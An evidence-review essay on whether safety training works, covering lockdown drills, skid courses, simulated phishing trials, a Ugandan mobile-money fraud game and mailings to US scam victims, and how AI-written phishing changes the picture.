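Two 15-minute drills a year for 50 million pupils also take 25 million hours. If they prevented ten deaths a year, which would be impressive for such a rare hazard, that time would cost about $36 million per life saved, valued at the $14.50 an hour used for Denmark's CPR courses. The Danish figure was $2.8 million, even assuming the courses saved only five people. Lockdowns also help against other intruders and can prevent injuries as well as deaths, so this comparison somewhat understates their benefits. But the five drills a year that Minnesota requires are hard to justify on these numbers.

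Better locks would be a more passive form of protection. In 2021–22, only 76.1% of public schools reported classrooms that people could lock from the inside, so many schools were rehearsing lockdowns without the most useful equipment. Someone still has to turn the lock, usually a teacher, so a school could practice often with staff and only occasionally with children.

### Skid training and overconfidence

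Norway added compulsory courses on slippery-road driving to its driver training in 1979. Alf Glad of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics evaluated the courses in 1988 and found an increase in slippery-road crashes among young men, the group most in need of protection.

Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. *Does Increased Confidence Among Novice Drivers Imply a Decrease in Safety?*, a 2004 paper by Ari Katila and colleagues at the University of Turku, reports that the training made new drivers more confident on slippery roads but did not clearly change how often they crashed there. The Finnish result is more reassuring than the Norwegian one, but every new driver still paid for a course with no visible benefit. Neither country assigned drivers to the training at random, so changes in weather, traffic or policing could have affected the crash figures.

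An experiment by the Swedish researcher Nils Petter Gregersen, published in 1996, helps explain how such a course could backfire. He randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups. One group practiced braking and swerving on a slippery surface to get as good at it as they could in the time available. The other group had a lesson designed to show them that they could not rely on their skill in an emergency. A week later, both groups performed about equally well, but the drivers who had practiced rated their own ability higher.

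That confidence is dangerous if it makes people drive faster. A car's braking distance is roughly

*d* = *v*² ÷ (2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the grip between tires and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On smooth ice, with *μ* at about 0.1, a car needs roughly 98 meters to stop from 50 km/h and 119 meters from 55 km/h. A driver who goes 10% faster after a skid course would therefore need to brake about 21% harder just to stop in the same distance as before. Confident drivers may also make trips on icy nights that they would once have put off. Neither Nordic evaluation proves that this is what happened, but it would explain why a driver could learn something useful and still be no safer.

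Reviews of other driver education are also discouraging. For Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical and public health research, Katharine Ker and colleagues pooled randomized trials of courses for people who already had a license. Trained drivers had 0.98 times the crash risk of untrained drivers, with an uncertainty interval from 0.96 to 1.01. Most of the trials were American and did not involve skid training, so they show only that driver education in general has little effect. In another Cochrane review, Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan examined three trials of driver education in schools, with 17,965 participants. The lessons led teenagers to get their licenses earlier, and Roberts and Kwan found no evidence that they reduced crashes. A course can increase the total number of crashes by putting inexperienced people on the road sooner, even if it makes no one a worse driver.

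### Practice without the harm

The New York schools taught lockdown without actors, gunfire or surprise. Principals announced that each one was a drill, and staff answered questions afterward. In four out of five classrooms, people learned to do every step correctly, so fear was evidently not necessary for learning the steps. Nobody knows whether frightened children would have remembered the steps better in a real attack, and that possibility is too speculative to justify frightening millions of children.

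Deception also teaches people to doubt those who warn them. One fifth-grader hid in a school bathroom, terrified, even though the loudspeaker had announced a drill, because she thought the staff might be lying to keep everyone calm. Employers run a similar risk when they test staff with alarming fake phishing emails.

False confidence is harder to notice than distress, because trainees enjoy it and tell the organizers that the course went well. Removing the frightening parts of a drill does not prevent it. In six of the New York studies, researchers measured preparedness partly by asking people whether they agreed that "I know what to do." A driver made overconfident by a skid course would probably agree too. Gregersen used a better method, which was to ask trainees to predict how well they would do, test them, and compare the results with the predictions.

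## Simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health

Many employers run surprise drills called simulated phishing, in which they send staff imitations of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the mistake. This is called embedded training because the lesson comes right after the click. Staff usually also take an annual online course with videos and quizzes, often because an insurer or regulator requires it. Grant Ho, a computer scientist, says in the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* that these requirements are "probably not providing good value in their current form."

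Ho's view rests on a trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed how 19,789 employees responded to eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. Neither the annual course nor the embedded training made much difference.

### Five groups and ten fake emails

The hospital randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950. On roughly one day a month, each person received one of ten fake emails, and failed the test by clicking the link. The next page depended on the group:

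- **Control:** an error page that didn't mention phishing.
- **Generic static:** a page of tips on avoiding phishing.
- **Generic interactive:** questions and answers about an example email.
- **Contextual static:** a page of tips about the email the person had just fallen for, with the warning signs in red.
- **Contextual interactive:** questions and answers about that same email.

Within each group, employees received the emails in one of four orders, which helped the researchers separate the effect of training from the effect of each email's difficulty. This was essential because some emails drew far more clicks than others. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a notice about a new vacation policy.

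Each employee had to repeat the annual course a year after last completing it, so at any time some had just finished it and others were months past it or overdue. If the course taught people to avoid phishing and the effect then faded, those who had finished recently should have clicked less than the others.

### What the training achieved

Recent trainees clicked as often as everyone else. With each additional 30 days since the course, the odds of failing changed by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero and in the wrong direction. Everyone had taken the course at some point, so this comparison couldn't detect a permanent benefit. But such a benefit seems unlikely, since Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within five months. If the course takes half an hour, the hospital's employees spend nearly 9,900 hours a year on it,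 worth about $143,000 at $14.50 an hour.

Embedded training did a little better. Across the ten emails, the average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the four training groups than in the control group. After adjusting for the type of email and other differences, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of failure by 9.5%. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain was small and uneven.

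| Fake email | Control group | Range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

No type of training was consistently the best. Switching from the password email to the vacation email would raise an attacker's click rate by about 29 percentage points, many times the reduction from training.

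Even the 1.7-point difference may have come from employees growing warier of every link rather than getting better at spotting fake emails. The trial counted only clicks on fake emails, not how often employees mistook real ones for fakes.

### Ten seconds on the training page

One reason the effect was small is that employees spent little time on the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The recorded time was zero in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the type of training, although software that blocks web scripts may account for some of those.

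The lesson also reached few people at a time, because only those who fell for a fake email saw it, and a typical email caught about 10% of its recipients. The share of employees who had failed at least once rose from about 10% by the end of the first month to 56% by the end of the eighth, so training only people who have already clicked leaves out most of those who will click later.

Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. Interactive lessons may work when people complete them, but employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful with email.

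Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against selection. Employees who finished a static lesson did no better than those who didn't, although careful people should have been more likely to finish that one too. However, employees could finish a static lesson by scrolling down and clicking a button, whereas they had to answer all the questions to finish an interactive one. They completed 33% of the generic static sessions but only 16% of the generic interactive ones. Those who finished the harder task may well have been a more careful group. To settle this, an employer would have to choose people at random and get them to finish the lesson.

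Each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing later. Selection could also explain this, since only people who keep failing can complete several lessons. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but that number is an imperfect measure of how easily someone falls for phishing. They found no similar increase with interactive lessons, so the static page itself may have done some harm.

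### Why other studies found harm or large gains

An earlier randomized trial makes that harm more plausible. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent eight fake emails over 15 months to 14,733 employees of a large company. Half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling software hidden in an attachment. The other half saw no training. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 3,087 clicks and 2,155 dangerous actions in the other half. As a share of emails sent, dangerous actions were about one percentage point more common with training.

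False reassurance may explain this. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. These percentages are rough because the survey had only 151 complete responses. But in later interviews at a Swiss company, one employee also described the page as a feature IT had built for protection.

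Those interviews were part of a second trial by Lain, Jost and colleagues, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). The researchers wanted to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective, so they sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some employees who failed saw a training page immediately. Others received no lesson, but the next morning they got an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group were not told that they had failed.

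Among employees who had failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those shown the training page and 1.5% of those shown only the warning. These figures represent only about ten, one and two people, so the exact percentages mean little. But the warning worked about as well as the lesson, and most of the people interviewed hadn't read the lesson. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. Neither compulsory lessons for people who had failed twice nor a box of chocolates for reporting fake emails brought a detectable improvement.

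A reminder effect would help explain why the three trials found different results. The 2024 trial sent an email about every two weeks and found a benefit, UC San Diego Health sent one a month and found a small benefit, and the 2021 trial sent one about every two months and found harm. The trials also treated their control groups differently and defined failure differently, so timing is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, an employer would have to keep sending reminders indefinitely.

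*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favorable recent result. The study followed about 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European company, where anyone who failed a simulated phishing test had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter, and the paper reports a 52% reduction within six to eight months.

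However, this study had no control group, and the emails changed from month to month. The 31 templates had failure rates from 0% to 36%, so a run of easier emails could have halved the average without anyone learning anything. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many people were on vacation. Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who failed once didn't fail again. But 64.5% of all employees never failed, so most people who failed once might have passed the remaining tests without the lesson. Compulsory training may still work better than voluntary training, but this study can't show it. Ho and colleagues say that an experiment by Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) with about 5,000 employees at an Israeli financial institution had the same weakness.

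Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to make up for the lack of a control group with statistics. They used records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large American university ran between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap probably reflects lasting differences between people, such as jobs with more email. After trying to adjust for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the lesson after it raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

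The range reflects two ways of adjusting the data. The model that gives the lower figure adjusts more fully for stable differences between employees. The model that gives the higher figure also corrects for how earlier clicks determined who got a lesson, but it may leave some of the stable differences in. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so neither model can separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. The estimates therefore don't show that an employee who clicks would be better off without the lesson, but they make it unlikely that the lesson made clickers safer than average.

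The lesson's design seemed to matter. The increase almost disappeared when the page explained how the email had played on the reader's emotions and told them how to report such emails. The university didn't assign these designs at random, though, so a future trial would need to test whether the design caused the difference.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a randomized trial of lectures, with and without interactive exercises, with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They found no significant effect on clicking or reporting, but the untrained group had only 462 people. With a click rate of around 10%, the margin of error on the comparison is nearly three percentage points either way, so the trial couldn't rule out a gain as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. In an earlier poster from the project, *Does Phishing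 Training Work?* (2025), they had reported that interactive training increased reporting by 37%, but the full study did not confirm that effect.

The controlled trials suggest that training has an effect between slight harm and slight benefit, and that frequent reminders help for a short time. The studies that report large improvements can't separate the effect of training from the effect of easier emails.

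### When one click is enough

A small improvement from training is worth even less when everyone shares the same computer system. Suppose a fake email fools 10% of a company's 1,000 employees. Training that lowers the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points would reduce the number of clicks from 100 to 83. If each click cost one person money, there would be 17 fewer victims, but a criminal who wants to get into the company's network may need only one employee's password.

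If each recipient has a probability *p* of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients clicks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one click, untrained (10%) | Chance of at least one click, trained (8.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.98% |

The company would have to cut the failure rate to about 0.07% to have an even chance that none of 1,000 recipients clicks. No training program in these studies achieved a rate close to that.

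The formula somewhat overstates the risk. Colleagues warn one another, so clicks aren't fully independent. Some people also close the page without typing anything, and in the 2021 trial about 73% of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action. Fewer clicks still mean fewer accounts for the IT department to secure, but a defense that depends on every employee can fail when one of them is careless once. Specialist measures can help by blocking the email or making a click less dangerous.

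### Filters, warnings and passkeys

A setup error at UC San Diego Health produced some evidence on email filtering. The hospital had to create an exception so that Microsoft's email filter would let the fake phishing emails through. During two months of the study, someone set it up incorrectly for part of the control group, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the fake emails to those employees. No form of training had nearly as large an effect. The comparison favors the filter, though, because the emails came from a commercial library of phishing templates, which a filter may recognize easily, while criminals adapt their messages until some get through.

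When a filter can't clearly classify an email as safe or malicious, it can deliver the email with a warning. In their 2021 trial, Lain and colleagues placed a warning above the fake emails that some employees received. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times. Groups of about the same size clicked 1,427 times with a short warning (64% fewer) and 1,289 times with a detailed one (67% fewer). In the company with 100 clicks, a short warning would leave about 36, compared with 83 after training.

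A warning works only if the reader heeds it, so it is only partly a passive measure. The company put the experimental warnings on the fake emails but not on other suspicious messages, so employees might have learned that a warning meant a test. In everyday use, some warnings would appear on harmless emails, and people would probably pay less attention to the warnings over time.

Passkeys and hardware keys make a stolen password much less useful. When a user registers with a website, the user's phone or computer creates a pair of digital keys, sends one to the website and keeps the other secret. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it with the secret key. The device does this only for the website address where the user registered. A fake website has a different address, so it gets no usable signature, however convincing it looks. A hardware key is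 a small device that plugs into a computer and does the same job.

The evidence for this is strong. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring hardware keys. Google had no control group, and its employees know more about computers than most people. But in 2019 its researchers reported that, among ordinary users, login codes sent by text message stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied only on hardware keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

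UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* likewise recommends two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. The trial didn't test either. Ho and colleagues add that strong login methods protect against only some kinds of phishing and can be awkward to use. A passkey doesn't stop an employee from opening a malicious attachment or paying a false invoice, and it offers little protection if the website still accepts a password as a backup.

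### What staff add by reporting

Employees can also help specialists by reporting suspicious emails. In the 2021 trial, the company added a reporting button to its email program. About 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, 8 to 25 of them would report it. One report would probably arrive within five minutes, and the IT department could then delete the other copies and block the website.

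In the last five months of the trial, employees also sent in 918 reports of real phishing and other malicious emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails. The number of reports held steady over the 15 months, and employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

False alarms were common but made little work for the IT staff. Of 7,191 reports about emails that weren't part of the trial, 3,531 concerned harmless messages. Software sorted most of them, and the staff had to look at only about 1.5 a day. An employee who is unsure about an email can therefore report it with almost no trouble to anyone, rather than delete it and risk losing a genuine message.

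Reports often come too late to prevent the first click. When Rozema and Davis looked at each combination of fake email and training group, a report came before any click in 36% to 55% of cases. A targeted email to a single person may never be reported. Reporting works best for limiting an attack that has already begun, and people who fell for the email can report it too. In the 2021 trial, 6% of untrained employees who took a dangerous action reported the email immediately afterward. In a real attack, such a report would give the IT department a chance to change the employee's password before a criminal used it.

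### Tests that cost trust

Realistic tests have to deceive people, and the most effective deceptions involve things employees care about. In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff a test email promising a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it and learned two days later that there was no bonus and that they had to repeat their security training. The company apologized after the story reached the press.

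In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent a phishing test that announced a case of Ebola on campus. The university apologized and acknowledged that the message had caused unnecessary panic and could undermine trust in public health messages. In a milder case, the company in the 2021 trial canceled a fake email from its chief executive because the message confused staff.

No one appears to have measured whether people at these organizations later ignored genuine announcements. But as with deceptive school drills, staff might dismiss a real emergency alert as a test, which would be a serious failure at a hospital or university. Employees don't always resent simulated phishing. Most of the 25 people interviewed for the 2024 trial approved of it, although they had volunteered to talk and their company had run such tests for years.

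An employer could keep reminding staff about phishing without trying to trick them. Lain and colleagues suggest sending emails that are openly labeled as practice and ask the recipient to report them, much as most fire drills are now scheduled in advance. This would let everyone practice using the reporting button, including the 90% who normally learn nothing from a test. Employers could no longer measure how many people a real attack might fool, but they would lose little because the click rate depends so heavily on the choice of email.

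### What AI-written phishing changes

Much phishing training teaches people to look for mistakes, such as bad spelling, odd formatting and messages that don't fit their work, but AI systems can write fluent emails in any language and tailor each one to its recipient. Rozema and Davis rated their fake emails on a scale from the American standards institute NIST, which counts the visible warning signs in an email and considers how well it fits the recipient's job. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the difficult ones. If AI lets a criminal turn easy emails into difficult ones, the click rate would rise by eight percentage points, nearly five times the benefit of embedded training at UC San Diego Health.

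Two direct comparisons suggest that criminals can now use AI to produce expert-quality phishing emails without paying an expert for each one. Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in a 2024 experiment. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported in 2025 that its AI system's emails had become 24% more effective than those of its human experts, after being less effective the year before. Heiding's experiment was small and Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but both found that AI now does at least as well as the experts.

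None of the workplace trials compared training against AI-written and human-written emails, so nobody knows whether the 1.7-point gain would hold against AI-written ones. Filters have fewer clues when every copy of an email is worded differently, although they can still check the sender and the link. Passkeys work however well an email is written, which makes them the better investment against stolen passwords. They offer no protection when an email asks for a payment to a new bank account. For those requests, staff need a verification routine, a fixed action that checks a request through a separate trusted channel, such as calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

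## A phone game against mobile-money fraud in Uganda

Most scam targets have no employer or IT department to prompt them to follow a verification routine. The best evidence that ordinary people can learn one comes from Uganda, where many people use mobile money, an account on their phone for keeping and sending money. Scammers call users to get their PIN or talk them into making a payment. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) describes a randomized trial of an audio game with 27,162 mobile-money users. Six to nine months later, people in the group offered the game were about 20% less likely to say they had recently lost money to fraud.

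### Stop, check, act

The game works on any phone and requires no reading. Callers hear a story about Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business. One scammer asks for their PIN, another pretends to work for the mobile-money company, and a third says they have won a prize. At each decision, the listener presses a key to choose a response and then hears the result. The game takes about 18 minutes.

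The story teaches a three-step routine. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organization that helped run the trial, compares it to crossing a street in *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*. "Stop" means recognizing the risk and getting away from the caller. "Check" means asking a person or source the user already trusts. "Act" means responding, such as by reporting the number. The researchers chose these steps because fraud victims said in interviews that scammers had rushed them and discouraged them from consulting anyone.

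The researchers offered the game to a random half of the users for three months and paid players about 27 cents for each of its two levels. According to IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud*, 10,656 people opted in and 93% of them finished both levels. About 73% of everyone offered the game therefore completed it, a far higher rate than for the phishing lessons at UC San Diego Health.

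### What the players reported

| In the final survey | Control group | Game group |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Lost money to fraud (women only) | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Reported a fraud attempt | 23.2% | 35.6% |
| Shared phone, SIM or PIN information | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards in their name | 21.2% | 24.9% |
| Saved through mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% |

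Bird and Mazer say trained users lost 20% less money. The figure almost certainly refers to the number of victims, since a fall from 7.1% to 5.7% is a reduction of 20%. GASA, an international anti-scam alliance, uses both descriptions interchangeably in *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*. If the game mainly prevented small losses, the amount of money lost would have fallen by less than the number of victims.

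The benefit may also have gone mostly to women. If half the users were women, the share of men who fell victim would have dropped by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The 1.4-point reduction appears to be an average over everyone offered the game, including those who never played. Bird and Mazer estimate that offering it to 11.4 million Ugandans would prevent at least 160,000 cases of fraud a year, which is 1.4% of 11.4 million. If the game did nothing for people who didn't finish it, the reduction among those who finished would be about 1.9 points. Counting everyone is the right approach, because people who choose to play may already be more careful than those who don't.

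All the outcomes in the table are self-reported. People who have just learned to avoid scams may be embarrassed to admit that they fell for one, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also recognize frauds that others miss, which would understate it. Neither Bird and Mazer's brief nor IPA's summaries give the number of people who answered the final survey. A difference of 1.4 points would be statistically significant with roughly 2,300 answers in each group, so the result could be real even if most participants dropped out. But it could be misleading if victims were harder to reach in one group than in the other.

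The survey also doesn't show that players were still better protected when they took it. They were asked about the previous six months, six to nine months after the game, and most of the prevented losses could have come early in that period.

Complaints to Uganda's communications regulator are the only outcome that doesn't depend on memory. Bird and Mazer report that trained users filed 67% more complaints, and that the share of users who complained rose by 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%. These figures don't match, since 0.36 is about 51% of 0.7. It would be 67% of a base of about 0.54%. The 67% figure may therefore compare trained users with a different group, perhaps the untrained users who received text messages, whose complaint rate was lower than that of the rest of the control group.

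In either case, the increase is about four people per 1,000. In the survey, the share of people who said they had made any formal complaint rose from 18.7% to 24.7%. People can complain to the phone company or the police instead of the regulator, but the gap is a reason to treat the survey answers with caution. More complaints also don't prove that fewer people lost money. Bird and Mazer, in the 2026 conference abstract *Building critical capabilities against digital deception*, interpret the increase in complaints as a sign that users had become more willing to speak up.

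The game does not seem to have scared people away from mobile money. More of the trained users saved and borrowed through their phones, and the share who felt the service was becoming safer rose by 5.3 percentage points. But the trial didn't test whether players could tell a scammer's call from a genuine one.

### Was it the practice?

Bird and Mazer credit the results to practice rather than information. They texted fraud advice to some untrained users, whose scores on a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and habits barely changed (by 0.026 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). Trained users who received texts, however, filed more complaints. They conclude that reminders work only for people who already know what to do.

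The trial supports only part of that conclusion. By IPA's account, everyone in the game group received seven texts, while the untrained users received two. No trained users went without texts, so the trial can't show how much the texts added to the game. It also had no group that spent 18 minutes on ordinary advice. It shows that the game, payment and reminders together did better than two texts, but not how much of the benefit came from practice.

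Practice doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), an experiment on scam emails with younger and older adults, some participants read advice and others had interactive training. Neither group got better at telling scams from genuine emails, and both became more likely to call an email a scam. A game that teaches people to break off contact and check may have an advantage because it doesn't rely on them to judge the message correctly.

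### Do the benefits exceed the costs?

Bird and Mazer estimate that a national program would save users $3.5 million to $4.5 million a year, based on an average loss of $22. They estimate that the program would cost about $30,000 a year if phone companies carried the calls and texts for free, so each dollar spent would save $117 to $150. At commercial rates, it would cost $789,000 a year, and each dollar would save $4.40 to $5.70.

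The higher ratios depend largely on who pays. A phone company that waives its charges still has to carry millions of 18-minute calls, though this may cost little if its network has spare capacity. The 4-to-1 figure better reflects what the program would cost society, but it leaves out two other expenses.

The first is the payment to players. Bird and Mazer assume that 72.7% of users would finish the game, as they did in the trial. Paying 8.3 million people 54 cents each would cost about $4.5 million, as much as the highest estimate of the savings. Fewer people might play without the payments, and the trial didn't test how many would finish the game unpaid. A lottery or free airtime could be cheaper.

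The cost estimate also leaves out users' time. At 18 minutes each, they would spend about 2.5 million hours. If an hour is worth 50 cents, that adds $1.2 million, and the benefit-cost ratio at commercial rates falls to about two to one, even without payments. Herley criticized security advice for imposing this burden on users, but here the benefits may still exceed it.

The savings could also be underestimated. An earlier IPA projection used a loss of about $39 per victim, which would raise the savings by more than three-quarters. The estimates also leave out distress and the benefits of safer saving. The program is probably worth its cost if people will play without being paid, but a ratio of 150 to one is not a realistic guide for other countries.

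### Why tips can make people suspicious of everything

Most public training against scams consists of tips, and an experiment in Kenya shows their main weakness. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) showed 1,000 people 12 text messages, eight of them scams and four genuine messages from banks and phone companies. After the first six, half the participants spent about a minute on an animation with the common advice to watch for bad spelling and grammar, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN or password.

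In the control group, people correctly identified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages in the second half. People given tips caught eight percentage points more of the scams but recognized nine points fewer of the genuine messages. The tips made them more inclined to label any message a scam, while their ability to tell scams from genuine messages barely changed (*d′*, the signal detection measure of this ability, was about 1.05 without tips and 1.04 with them). The tips also made people more confident. Paying participants for correct answers didn't change the pattern.

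Part of the problem lay with the banks and phone companies. Two of the four genuine messages had features that the tips warned about, and those were the two that people began to reject. If a bank stopped sending shortened links, the advice would become more accurate without any extra training. However, the tips also helped people catch the one scam that had none of the listed features, which suggests that general suspicion played a part too.

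The experiment probably understates how well tips work in daily life, because Kubilay and colleagues deliberately chose messages that were hard to classify. On the easier messages, the tips helped people detect scams without making them reject genuine messages. But the tips mainly helped participants with more education and more experience of digital payments. A national campaign based on such tips could leave the people who most need help no better at judging messages.

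### How quickly the lessons fade

Tips can help people distinguish fraudulent offers from legitimate ones when the tips match the type of fraud. In *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) tested a short video and a short text about investment fraud on a representative sample of American adults. According to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, participants then considered three investments, two of which showed signs of fraud. The training reduced interest in the fraudulent offers without putting people off investing in general.

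Six months later, people who had seen the video or text once and received no reminder were no better at spotting fraudulent offers than the control group, according to a summary by USC Schaeffer, a research center at the University of Southern California. Those who received a reminder after three months still did better. So a reminder can preserve what people learned from a few minutes of plain instruction, without a game. That counts against Bird and Mazer's view that reminders work only if people have practiced first, although choosing between hypothetical investments is much easier than resisting a live caller.

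The effect of Britain's nationwide Stop! Think Fraud campaign faded within weeks. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, launched it in February 2024 with billboards and advertisements on television, radio and YouTube. BioCatch's *A good start with a missed landing* reports that, according to the official evaluation, the campaign reached 96% of people and 65% recognized it when prompted. In behavioral experiments, people who had seen the campaign were 27% less likely to fall for a scam immediately afterward, but only 8% less likely six weeks later. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that advertising is not enough.

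If the effect faded at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half weeks. BioCatch says the whole population would need to see the campaign roughly every four weeks. Even then, at that rate, the reduction would drop to about 12% just before each new round and average about 18%. These results come from experiments, so the effect on actual fraud could be smaller.

National crime figures can't show whether the campaign reduced fraud. Modern Civil Service's *Stop! Think Fraud* (2024), a government blog post published two months after the launch, mentions a 13% drop in fraud since the government published its fraud strategy in May 2023. The campaign began nine months into that period, so it can't explain most of the drop. The UK government nevertheless plans to extend the campaign to more types of fraud, according to its *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029*.

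### Letters to people who had already paid

Training everyone repeatedly is expensive, so another option is to train people who have already fallen for a scam. The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime, can identify some of them because it intercepts payments mailed to scammers. It returns the payments to the senders after about three months.

Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, used the return addresses to run a trial. They sent one group a letter saying that the household had paid a scammer and explaining how to recognize other scams. A second group received the same letter and "Fraud Fighter" materials, including a newspaper and a thank-you card, in five mailings two weeks apart. The control group received only the returned payment. The researchers then checked newly intercepted mail for envelopes from these households.

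| Group | Addresses | Paid another scammer within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
| Five mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

This is better evidence than a survey, because the researchers observed whether people sent money. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five-point reduction from repeated mailings is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.029). The difference for the single letter could easily be due to chance. The larger reduction is 18% in relative terms, although *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) puts it at 22%.

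The mailings did little visible harm. Of the recipients who answered a survey, only about 3% to 5% were angry at the postal inspectors, and about 85% wanted to hear from them again if they responded to another scam.

Training people at high risk takes far fewer lessons for each person protected. The mailings stopped about one in 20 households from paying another scammer, while the Ugandan game stopped about one in 71 people offered it from losing money. Mail fraud losses are also heavily concentrated among repeat victims. Langton and colleagues analyzed records that inspectors seized from four mail scams with 1.4 million victims. The 9% of victims who paid more than 20 times supplied 62% of the money, while the 38% who paid only once supplied 3%.

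But although the mailings seem to have helped occasional victims, they may not have helped those who lose the most. Most households in the trial had been paying scammers on and off for years. Among these households, 17.7% of controls paid exactly once during the four months, compared with 11.7% of those who got five mailings. The share that paid two or more times was 13.9% in both groups.

A typical payment in the seized records was $24 to $34. If the mailings prevented one such payment in every 20 households, they saved less than $2 per household in four months, probably less than it costs to print and post five items. The savings could grow over time, because scammers sell each other the addresses of people who pay. But a staff vacancy at the Postal Inspection Service ended the monitoring early, less than three months after the last mailing, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

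The researchers also dropped addresses where mail couldn't be delivered, which removed 24% of the five-mailing group and 20% of the control group. This probably didn't create the benefit, because no one sends payments from a dead address. Leaving more dead addresses in the control group would have made the mailings look less effective.

Practitioners also favor targeted education. GASA's *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults?* describes a study in which police officers, bank employees and other professionals rated personal, specific education as much stronger than mass campaigns, which they rated as weak. These are opinions rather than trial evidence, but they agree with the postal results. In the postal trial, specialists had already intercepted the envelopes, which was the more reliable step because those payments never reached the scammers.

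### Which parts survive AI

Most of these scams didn't use AI. The American victims answered printed letters about sweepstakes and psychics. Kubilay and colleagues collected their Kenyan messages mainly from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Ugandan game simulated phone scams that need no AI. The trials show that people can learn to resist some kinds of fraud, but none tested the lessons against cloned voices or chatbots.

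Refusing to share a PIN should still protect mobile-money users against AI-enabled scams, because the rule applies no matter who is asking or how convincingly they imitate a company employee. Checking a request through another channel should also still work, including against calls that imitate a relative's voice, as long as the scammer didn't supply the number.

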